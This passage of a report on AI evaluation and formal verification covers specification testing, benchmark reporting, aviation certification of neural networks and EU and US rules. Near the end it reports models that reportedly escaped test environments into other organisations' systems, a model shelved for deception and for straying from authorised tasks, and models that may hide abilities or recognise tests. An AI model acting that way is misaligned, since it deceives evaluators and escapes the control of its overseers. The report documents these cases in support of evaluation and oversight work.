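Showing a model the program before it writes the specification can make the specification worse. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models wrote specifications for programs that contained mistakes. The faulty code misled GPT-5.4-mini in 38 of the specifications it wrote for two groups of programs, and another 25 were merely too weak. A specification that describes the mistake will let the faulty program pass. A developer can reduce this risk by having someone write the specification from the requirements before anyone writes the program.

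### Testing a specification

An auditor can test a specification by checking whether bad programs pass it. A common method is to make many small changes to a program and count how many of the altered versions fail verification. This count can overstate how much the specification catches. In an example from *Spec-Harness* (2026), a detailed specification scored 0.94, while an empty one scored 0.09 instead of 0 because the verifier had rejected one altered program for an unrelated reason.

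The auditor should also check that some input can meet all the input conditions. If case B's specification mistakenly required an altitude above 10,000 feet and below 5,000 feet, no input would satisfy it, and the verifier could correctly prove anything about the network's advice. Silva and colleagues guard against this by running the verifier on a plainly false statement. If the verifier proves it, the assumptions contradict each other.

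Agarwal and colleagues sort their examples into four kinds, which also suit case B:

| Example to try | What a wrong verdict means |
|---|---|
| Sensor readings from a normal flight, which the specification should cover | The proof does not apply to some real flights |
| Impossible readings, such as a negative air pressure, which it should exclude | The manufacturer has to prove more than it needs to |
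| Good advice, which it should allow | A good network could fail verification |
| Dangerous advice, which it should forbid | A dangerous network could pass |

Case B's specification fails the last check. Suppose the six readings include height above the ground, with a stated range that goes down to 300 feet. The specification allows the network to recommend a descent of 1,900 feet per minute at that height, and the aircraft would hit the ground in under ten seconds. The manufacturer wanted to claim that the network never gives dangerous advice, but replaced "dangerous" with a limit on vertical speed because that was easy to formalise. It could add a rule that the network never recommends a descent below 1,000 feet, but an aircraft has to descend below that height to land. Someone who understands flying has to decide when the rule should apply, and the verifier then has to run again on the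 new specification.

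## Reporting test and verification results so that others can check them

If the manufacturer published case B's specification, a pilot would quickly notice that it allows a steep descent at 300 feet. A pilot who read only "formally verified" in a brochure would not learn this. Similarly, a reader told only that there were "no failures in 520 tests" would not learn that the scorer misses most harmful answers.

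Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking of any safety evaluation what the testers measured and what claims that supports. For example, a model that finds errors planted in published laboratory protocols may not be able to help someone work out why an experiment failed. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

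### What to report with a benchmark result

The table shows what a reader needs, with entries that case A's company might give.

| Item | Case A's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | How often the assistant gives harmful help, as defined in the test plan |
| Version and settings | Version 4.1, by its fixed identifier, with standard instructions and filters and default randomness |
| Choice of test items | 52 basic requests, four from each of 13 categories of harm, each worded in ten ways |
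| Scorer | The judge model and its version, full instructions, scale and threshold. It flagged 90 of 100 answers known to be harmful |
| Trials | One answer per request |
| Uncertainty | The upper limit on the harm rate, its confidence level and the assumed clustering of failures |
| Exclusions | Six requests ended in server errors, so the testers sent them again |
| Overlap with training data | The testers wrote the requests after pretraining, and nobody used them in training or to choose the final version |
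| Not covered | Long conversations, other languages, jailbreaks |

Small omissions can change what a score means. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from OpenAI's report on its model o3. On a virology troubleshooting test with one correct option per question, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. The test's designers later recommended a harder version, in which the model must pick every correct option, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI stated which format it used, but not that the easier format might hide a difference between the models.

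A benchmark's name is often too vague as well. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the statement "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to the accuracy that the company Artificial Analysis measured on the advanced part of MATH-500, one of several tests in the MATH family. Another "MATH" score could come from different questions.

Reports need to identify the model version just as carefully. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that Google and Anthropic let customers request a model by an alias, and that the model it refers to changes over time. If the company in case A reports a result for "the assistant", customers can't tell whether they are using the version it tested.

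The company should also report any tuning of the assistant's instructions or the scorer, since answers used for tuning are no longer a fair test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, suggests tuning on 70% to 80% of the items and reporting results only for the other 20% to 30%. In case A, that would leave 104 to 156 requests. If none failed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be between 1.9% and 2.8%, compared with 0.57% for 520 independent requests.

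The company should keep every answer and every verdict. If the supplier of a judge model withdraws it, nobody can repeat the scoring exactly, but another judge model or a person could still score the saved answers.

### What to report with a verification result

A report on a proof has to identify a few exact files and state what the verifier was allowed to assume.

| Item | Case B's entry |
|---|---|
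| Property | A file in a standard format with the six input ranges and the output limits |
| Network | The file for build 12 and its hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes |
| Tool | Name, exact version and settings |
| Precision | The number formats and rounding rules of the verifier and the installed program |
| Time limit and hardware | The limit for each property and the machine used |
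| Answers | How many properties the tool proved, refuted or left unknown |
| Tolerances | None |
| Assumptions | Readings stay within their ranges, and rounding changes the output by less than 10 feet per minute |
| Certificate | The certificate, the checker's version and the checker's answer |

The number of unknown answers matters because "no violations found" could describe 1,000 proofs or 1,000 time-outs. The number of unknowns depends on the time limit. VNN-COMP allows six hours in total for each benchmark, so its designer can give six properties an hour each or 100 properties 3.6 minutes each. For the robot arm's classifier, an honest summary would be "100 photographs proved, 900 unknown or not attempted".

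Software versions matter most for borderline counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues specify that they check counterexamples with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 and Python 3.12, on the type of processor the tool's developers chose. They also published their evaluation platform, so others can repeat the runs on their own machines.

#### Why the format of the property matters

Since its second year, VNN-COMP has used a format called VNN-LIB for properties. Version 1.0 was a subset of a language for general logic solvers. Ladner and colleagues explain that it had no well-defined syntax and no standard parser, the code that reads and interprets a file. Each team wrote its own, and the tools differed slightly in what they accepted.

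An invented example shows how a loose format could produce a false assurance. A VNN-LIB file describes the counterexample to look for, so case B's file would list the six ranges and two forbidden results, a vertical speed above 2,000 feet per minute and one below −2,000. Suppose the manufacturer puts the two results on separate lines. One tool might look for either result, while another might look for both at once. No speed is both above 2,000 and below −2,000, so the second tool would report "proved" for any network, including an unsafe one.

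VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, makes such differences much less likely. It has a formal grammar, strict type rules, and ready-made parsers for several programming languages. Unlike version 1.0, it can also express linear arithmetic constraints, such as a rule that the rate of descent in feet per minute must never exceed twice the height in feet. That rule would limit case B's network to 600 feet per minute at 300 feet. Version 2.0 also allows a property to involve several networks, so a manufacturer could compare build 12 with build 13.

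Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a 2.0 version, but tools fell back on the 1.0 version when the 2.0 version contained something they didn't recognise. A report should therefore state which file the tool read.

### Reporting guidance in late 2026

None of the main guidance documents binds anyone, though some developers have separate legal duties to report.

In January 2026, NIST announced a draft, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March. It had not published a final version by early December. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty (the subject of a separate NIST report, AI 800-3), share evaluation details, and qualify their claims. It also suggests publishing results for individual items and describes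 releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. The draft focuses on what models can do, but many of its practices also suit other properties.

Princeton University researchers asked NIST to add reliability. An agent that fails on the same 30% of tasks every time is easier to fix than one that fails on a different 30% each time, even though both score 70%. The researchers run each task five times to tell such agents apart, and they want reports to include the worst outcomes as well as the average. They also gave a good reason to release transcripts. In a customer-service benchmark, transcripts revealed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final scores did not show.

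Eighteen civil rights and civil society groups objected in the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA)'s *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that the draft gives too little guidance on testing for discrimination. NFHA had tested whether language models steer home buyers by race. Its staff found invented content and faulty prompt templates by reading the raw data, after automated scoring had missed them. The groups also asked NIST to recommend what an organisation should do when an evaluation reveals harm.

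NIST has since published two more drafts. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a four-stage method for designing an assessment of any kind of AI system. Comments closed on 6 October. Because each organisation builds the assessment around its own goals, two organisations could follow the method and publish results that aren't comparable. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduces a draft on uplift studies, which measure how much access to a model improves people's performance at a task. NIST is accepting comments on that draft until 22 February 2027.

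In July, AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first best-practice document from the International Network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The document builds on AI 800-2 and is for outside evaluators, who often have little money. It advises them to record the model version, the company serving the model, the code version, all settings, and whether safeguards were on. It also recommends checking the scorer against human judgements and reporting any remarks the model makes about being tested. It does not cover interpreting results, testing refusals, testing how models tend to behave, or most of the special problems of testing agents.

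*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is narrower and more exact. It lists 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. For example, a report should include a sample question, state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and describe any disagreement about what the results mean. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead. The criteria apply to the reporting, not the test, so a developer could meet every criterion by clearly describing a bad test, though the description would still help readers see that the test was bad.

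None of these documents focuses on tests like case A's, which measures whether an assistant gives harmful help. STREAM covers dangerous capabilities, the Network excludes refusal tests, and AI 800-2 concentrates on capabilities. Much of their advice still applies, as does Bean and colleagues' advice on designing a benchmark. For case B, the nearest equivalent is VNN-COMP's rules, which were written for a competition and do not cover whether a property matters for safety.

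### How well published reports meet these standards

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, and counting each set of alternatives once leaves 23. Of these, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report for at least one test, including eight that were met fully. No report met the other seven. None gave a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete result that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

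Individual tests did much worse than that combined total. The table shows the number of applicable criteria that each report met at least partly.

| Report | Test | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

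The Gemini report compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one of the six tests, which favors the model in that comparison. Even so, a reader worried about biological weapons would draw a very different conclusion from the chart with expert scores than from the original.

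These three reports were among the most detailed of their time, and some companies had published no reports for their leading models. All three came out before STREAM, so we can't tell from them whether the standard has improved reporting.

Reuel and colleagues examined far more results, about 102,000 scores for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks of all kinds. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider both reported a result, the outsiders filled in 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. The audit relies on shared databases, so it may count a setting as missing when a developer published it elsewhere.

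In the same audit, 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a result from only one party, so readers had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different settings could explain many of these gaps, but readers can't check that if the settings aren't reported.

Model cards cover safety less consistently than technical details. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that technical categories appeared in over 90% of 100 model cards, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. Large providers do better, and *Silent Updates* found that seven of nine publish numerical safety results and six compare versions. But a heading or a number isn't always useful. For example, Google's release blog for Gemini Flash 2.0 mentioned a review by an internal safety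 committee but gave no findings, procedures or benchmarks (*EvalCards*, 2025), so readers can't tell from it whether the model passed.

### Two claims rewritten

The company in Case A might want to advertise, "In safety testing, our assistant refused 100% of harmful requests." "Refused" is wrong because the scorer checked the answers for harmful help, not for refusals. The "100%" describes 520 answers, but "harmful requests" sounds like every harmful request.

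To find out what the company can say, start with the upper limit of 0.82% calculated earlier for 52 basic requests in ten wordings each, with an assumed correlation of 0.1. That is a limit on harm the scorer detects. The scorer found 90 of 100 known harmful answers, so its true detection rate could be as low as about 84%, the 95% lower limit. Dividing 0.82% by 0.84 gives just under 1%. Each of the two limits has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so by the union bound the company can be 90% confident in the result:

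> We tested version 4.1 of the assistant with its standard instructions and filters. We sent it ten English wordings of each of the 52 harmful requests from our test plan, 520 in all, each as the first message of a conversation. Our scorer, which detects about 90% of harmful answers, flagged none of the answers. Assuming that failures cluster as described in our test record, we are 90% confident that this version gives harmful help for fewer than 1 in 100 requests of these kinds. We did not test longer conversations, other languages or attempts to get round the filters.

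Case B's manufacturer might write: "Formal verification guarantees that our network never gives dangerous advice." Suppose it has proved the slightly stricter limit of 1,990 feet per minute and has an analysis of the rounding error. It could then write:

> A verifier proved that, for every combination of the six readings within the ranges in the attached file, the equations of build 12 recommend a vertical speed between −1,990 and +1,990 feet per minute. A separate program checked the proof. Rounding in the installed program changes the recommendation by less than 10 feet per minute, so the program's recommendation stays between −2,000 and +2,000. The proof does not cover readings outside those ranges, and our engineers estimate a 10% chance that such readings occur in flight. The proof also does not show that the advice is safe, since a descent of 1,900 feet per minute at a height of 300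 feet would be within the proven limits.

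## How regulators and certifiers use tests and proofs

Case B's manufacturer can publish an accurate statement of what it has proved, but it needs an aviation authority's approval before the network can be used in flight. Aviation authorities have had rules for testing software since the 1980s and for using proofs in place of tests since 2011. Rules for general-purpose models, such as the one behind case A's assistant, are much newer and deal almost entirely with tests.

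### Proofs that replace tests in aircraft software

The main standard for software in civil aircraft is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE wrote together. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it. The developer first works out what could happen if the software failed, and the worst effect determines the software's assurance level.

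| Level | Worst effect of a failure | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | Every statement and every outcome of each decision, with each condition shown to affect its decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | Every statement and every outcome of each decision |
| C | Major, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload | Every statement |
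| D | Minor | No coverage requirement |
| E | None | No coverage requirement |

Developers write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests ran. If some code never ran, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

Before 2011, a developer who wanted to use a proof had to justify it to the certification authority as an alternative method. NASA's *DO-330 case studies* explain that DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to the aircraft software standard DO-178C, removed that requirement. Developers can now use proofs for a few of the standard's objectives or as their main evidence for many of them. Airbus had already shown that this was practical. In 2002, according to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems, Airbus proved that code for the A380 airliner met its detailed requirements, and this replaced unit testing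 (running each small piece of code separately).

Case B's manufacturer could add a line of ordinary code to cut off recommendations beyond the limits. A tester would check that line by trying values just inside and just outside each limit. A proof covers every value, so it can replace those tests if the method meets DO-333's conditions. The method's notation must have a precise mathematical meaning. The developer must justify the claim that the method is sound, and must describe and justify every assumption, including those about the range of the data and the computer that will run the program.

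A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic could fail the condition about assumptions, so the manufacturer would also need to supply an analysis of the rounding error. Compilers can introduce mistakes, so developers need further evidence before a proof about source code can replace tests of the compiled program. They still have to run some tests on the type of computer used in the aircraft.

A proof doesn't run code, so there is no code coverage to measure. Under DO-333, the developer instead shows that the requirements are complete, that the proof covers each one fully, and that the code does nothing the requirements don't call for. This gives some protection against weak specifications, like the one met by a ladder program that always returned 0.

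The developer may also have to qualify the verifier, which means giving the authority evidence that the tool works. NASA sponsored a simulated qualification of Kind 2, a verification tool, and a study of whether developers could instead qualify a small program that checks proof certificates. Qualifying the checker would be much less work. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) similarly suggests that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. By that principle, a developer could let a language model write a proof, as long as a trusted checker accepted it.

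### Why code coverage means little for a neural network

Suppose an ordinary program contains the rule "if the height is below 1,000 feet and the descent is faster than 1,500 feet per minute, warn the pilots". The line that gives the warning runs only when the height is low and the descent is fast, so a tester has to try that dangerous situation to achieve full coverage.

A neural network could learn the same rule, but no line of its code would contain it. The code multiplies inputs by weights, adds the products, applies the ReLU function and repeats this for the next layer. Every input runs all of this code, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. This holds even if a programmer writes ReLU as a decision with two outcomes, because the same line runs for every neuron, and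 one input will usually switch some neurons on and others off.

Replacing the trained weights with random numbers wouldn't lower the coverage, even though the network's advice would be useless. Counting combinations of active and inactive neurons would distinguish the two networks better, but there are far too many combinations to test. Developers therefore need another way to show that they have tested enough.

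### EASA's learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. The developer has to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the training process and that the trained model meets its requirements, generalises to new data and is robust. EASA set out objectives for this in a 2024 concept paper, which it describes as usable but not yet definitive guidance.

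**Generalisation.** EASA asks for a numerical limit on how badly the model could do on new data. If each error counts between 0 and 1, and the $n$ test cases are independent and played no part in training, a standard result gives such a limit for the expected error $R$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the average error in the test. With 10,000 cases and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. If case B's network gave poor advice in 0.5% of the test cases, the limit would be 1.7%.

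If a developer uses the training data instead, the margin must allow for every network that training could have produced. A network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each has up to $2^{320{,}000}$ versions. With 10,000 training examples, the simplest formula for the margin gives about 3.3, which is useless because the error can't exceed 1. More refined theories give smaller margins, but Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine theory with extensive testing. EASA funded a research project, MLEAP, partly to find practical ways of producing these limits on error.

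A model can meet a limit on average error and still fail badly on a few inputs. EASA therefore also expects evidence that the model is robust to small disturbances, sensor noise and unusual conditions.

**Behaviour on the target hardware.** Developers usually train a model on powerful computers and install it on a much smaller one. EASA expects them to document every conversion and show that it hasn't made the model worse. If they later change the hardware or software platform, the earlier approval doesn't carry over automatically, and they must work out which evidence to produce again.

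EASA's study with Collins Aerospace examined where formal methods could help with these objectives, using the network that estimates the remaining life of bearings. The engineers used formal and statistical techniques to assess the quality of the network's data. They also checked the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. An intended behaviour might be that the estimated life never increases when measured wear does. EASA explains that maintenance staff would use the estimates on the ground, so the study did not test the case for relying on a proof in flight.

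| Evidence needed | What a test can contribute | What a proof can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Low average error on new data | An estimate with an uncertainty limit | Very little, because a proof takes no account of how often inputs occur |
| Robustness to small changes | Examples of failures, including failures in realistic bad weather | Coverage of every change within a precise limit |
| Intended behaviour | Checks on chosen cases | Coverage of a whole input range, if the network is small enough |
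| Same behaviour on the target hardware | A comparison of outputs on the same inputs | A limit on the rounding error |

No amount of this evidence is currently enough for the most critical functions. EASA initially won't accept applications with machine-learning components at level A or B, and it will accept only models that finish learning before installation. Placing a network inside a larger system doesn't lower the network's level. If the safety assessment found that case B's network could contribute to a crash despite the pilots' supervision, the network would probably be at level A or B. In that case, EASA would not approve it under this policy, even with a perfect proof.

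### The European rules and the joint standard in late 2026

EASA is turning its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The comment period closed in March 2026. On 10 September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments.

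The proposal contains general requirements for systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply these requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA had not published that proposal as of September, but its guidance is ahead of its rules. In June EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and operations in which no person may be present. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

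Developers also need an agreed way to show that they comply. EUROCAE and the American body SAE International have been working jointly on a standard, ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019. In August 2025 the joint group was dealing with about 1,800 comments from one ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* gave a later target, the third quarter of 2026. In early December, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

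The delay matters because EASA's proposal refers to the draft standard, and EASA had worried that the standard would not be ready in time. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, and only models that learn from labelled examples before installation. The group has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. The slides describe the restriction as a precaution against a new technology's unknowns.

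### The Recommended Cruise Level case

The FAA is learning from individual applications before it writes general rules. In its 2024 roadmap, the agency favours starting with low-criticality functions and with models that no longer change once installed.

Collins Aerospace chose a level D function, its Recommended Cruise Level software. The software suggests a good altitude to the pilots, who decide whether to follow the advice. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. In *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Collins engineer Kyle Ford explained that the company wanted to test the certification path, not to offer pilots something new. The work with the FAA took more than a year.

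Collins began with a paper describing the network, the conditions in which it should operate, its training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance, which is a statement of the evidence that would satisfy the existing regulations. They recorded it in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle questions its normal guidance doesn't cover. The agreement applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards. The FAA was no more lenient with the network for being only one part of a larger program.

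This is good evidence that a neural network can go through the existing process, but the example does not involve the hardest problems. DO-178C requires no code coverage at level D, so the FAA and Collins did not have to find a replacement for it. The older algorithm could presumably supply a correct answer for any test input, whereas nobody has a formula that recognises a worker in a photograph. Bad advice would usually waste fuel, and the pilots could ignore it. The published accounts come largely from Collins. Darren Cofer, who wrote about the case with Bezzecchi and Fabre, also works there.

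### The FAA's objection to process standards

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that ED-324 concentrates on how developers build a model and pays too little attention to the finished one. It wants applicants to set requirements for the model itself and to show that the installed system meets them. The requirements would cover:

- how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones
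- its expected error on new inputs, and the statistical confidence in that estimate
- its sensitivity to small changes of input
- whether the data cover all valid inputs
- its behaviour inside and outside the conditions for which it was designed

The working group would dispute part of this criticism. In slides it presented at an FAA meeting, it described the draft as performance-based, with system-level requirements for performance, data quality and process.

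DO-178C relies heavily on process because careful development gives some assurance against failures that are too rare to test for. For large aircraft, authorities expect catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. This approach works well for ordinary code because developers trace each line to a requirement, so anyone who checks the process also examines the program.

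Nobody can trace an individual weight in a neural network to a requirement. A developer could manage its data perfectly and still produce a network that makes dangerous errors in a small part of its input range. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assurance for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

The FAA's position is strongest at the levels that ED-324 covers. The worst failures allowed at level C are those with major effects, which authorities expect less than once in 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 300,000 hours without a failure, which is feasible in a simulator if the simulator is realistic. These rates apply to whole systems, not to software alone, but they show the difference in scale between levels C and A. At level A, direct measurement is infeasible and evidence about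 the training process is weak, which helps to explain why neither authority has a general method for that level.

Other researchers are trying to base approval on an explicit argument about the product. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply the Overarching Properties method to an AI system that helps align an aircraft with a runway. The developer argues that the intended behaviour is the right one, that the system implements it correctly, and that anything extra is harmless. In this respect, the argument resembles a safety case.

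The amount of evidence needed is also unsettled. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) list many kinds of evidence, including formal methods, but explicitly leave open how much would be enough for a given level of criticality.

### Evaluation duties for general-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act leaves most requirements for aircraft to aviation law, but it regulates general-purpose models directly. The strictest duties for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods and carry out and document adversarial testing. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The Act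 doesn't name a benchmark or set a maximum harm rate.

A code of practice for the EU AI Act was published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to run evaluations that are valid, relevant to real conditions and reproducible, and to reduce the chance that a model hides its abilities during a test. For the most serious risks, they normally have to involve independent outside evaluators. The code suggests question sets, simulated tasks, attacks by experts and studies of how much a model helps people. It does not call for formal proofs, which nobody could supply for the behaviour of a frontier model.

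The code also links evaluations to decisions. Each signatory must define in advance what level of risk it would accept, and must not release a model whose risk it judges unacceptable. It then sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining its decision. Because each company sets its own limits, two companies could obtain the same test results and reach opposite conclusions without breaking the code.

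In June 2026 the Council of the EU gave final approval to simplifying some AI rules (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), but the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models still took effect on 2 August. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). The power to evaluate matters most here because the Commission no longer has to rely on a company's own report.

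The Commission may soon have to decide how far these powers reach. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models had escaped from test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the outcome may depend on whether a test accidentally connected to the internet counts as real-world testing.

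### Proposed rules in the United States

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
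|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable for harm that their models' unintended actions caused to third parties |

Anthropic circulated a bill that would let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

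Who bears the burden of proof could matter more than which tests a law requires. Some catastrophic harms, such as help with a biological weapon once in ten million requests, are too rare for tests to show whether a model stays within the allowed rate. This lack of evidence can keep the model off the market if the developer needs approval, but it lets the model through if the government has to prove the danger in court. A law that requires more evaluations without assigning the burden of proof would leave the hardest cases undecided.

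### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers still make most release decisions. OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026, but shelved it after internal tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

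Failing the tests was enough to block release, because OpenAI required the model to meet its standards first. Passing would have removed one objection, but the model could still have behaved badly in situations the tests left out, or it could have passed because it recognised that it was being tested.

This difference is larger when one error is worse than the other. A company that considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, like the regulator in Kaur's calculation, should release a model only if the odds that it is unsafe are below 1 to 100. Suppose an unsafe model is three times as likely as a safe one to fail a test. A company that was 99.5% confident that its model was safe would start with odds of 1 to 199. A failure would raise them to 3 to 199, or about 1 to 66, so the company should wait. If a pass were equally strong evidence of safety, it would lower even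 odds only to 1 to 3, which is still far too high for release.

The failed test does not necessarily mean that the model would have harmed anyone. The scorer could have produced false alarms, for example, which OpenAI could investigate during the delay. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. An auditor who wants to use Astra's results should ask whether OpenAI guided Astra's training with the tests that GPT-6.1 failed.

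### What a certificate attests

Some certificates cover a product and others cover how a company works, but companies often cite both kinds as if they showed that a product is safe.

| Document | What it attests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Finding of compliance with DO-178C | The developer met the standard's objectives for that software's level | How often the software will fail |
| Type certificate for an aircraft | A particular design meets the safety rules within stated operating limits | Use outside those limits, and later changes to the design |
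| FAA authorisation for a piece of equipment | The equipment meets a minimum performance standard | Whether it is suitable for a particular aircraft, which needs a separate approval |
| Certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard | An organisation has a management system for AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities and risk assessments | Whether any particular model is safe |
| Model report under the EU code of practice | The provider has explained its evaluations and its decision. This is a report, not a certificate | Whether the Commission agrees |

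Case B's manufacturer would need more than one of these. A finding about its development process would support approving build 12 to run on a particular computer in a particular type of aircraft. Build 13 would need a review of the changes since build 12.

Case A's company could obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if its assistant gave harmful help in one in ten answers, as long as it had a proper system for assessing and managing such problems. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certificate. The certificate concerned how the company manages AI and was no evidence of how its models would behave in the cybersecurity tests of 2026. A customer who sees "certified" in an advertisement should ask which standard was used and what scope is printed on the certificate. If the scope names an organisation but no model version, the customer still needs test results for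 the version on sale.
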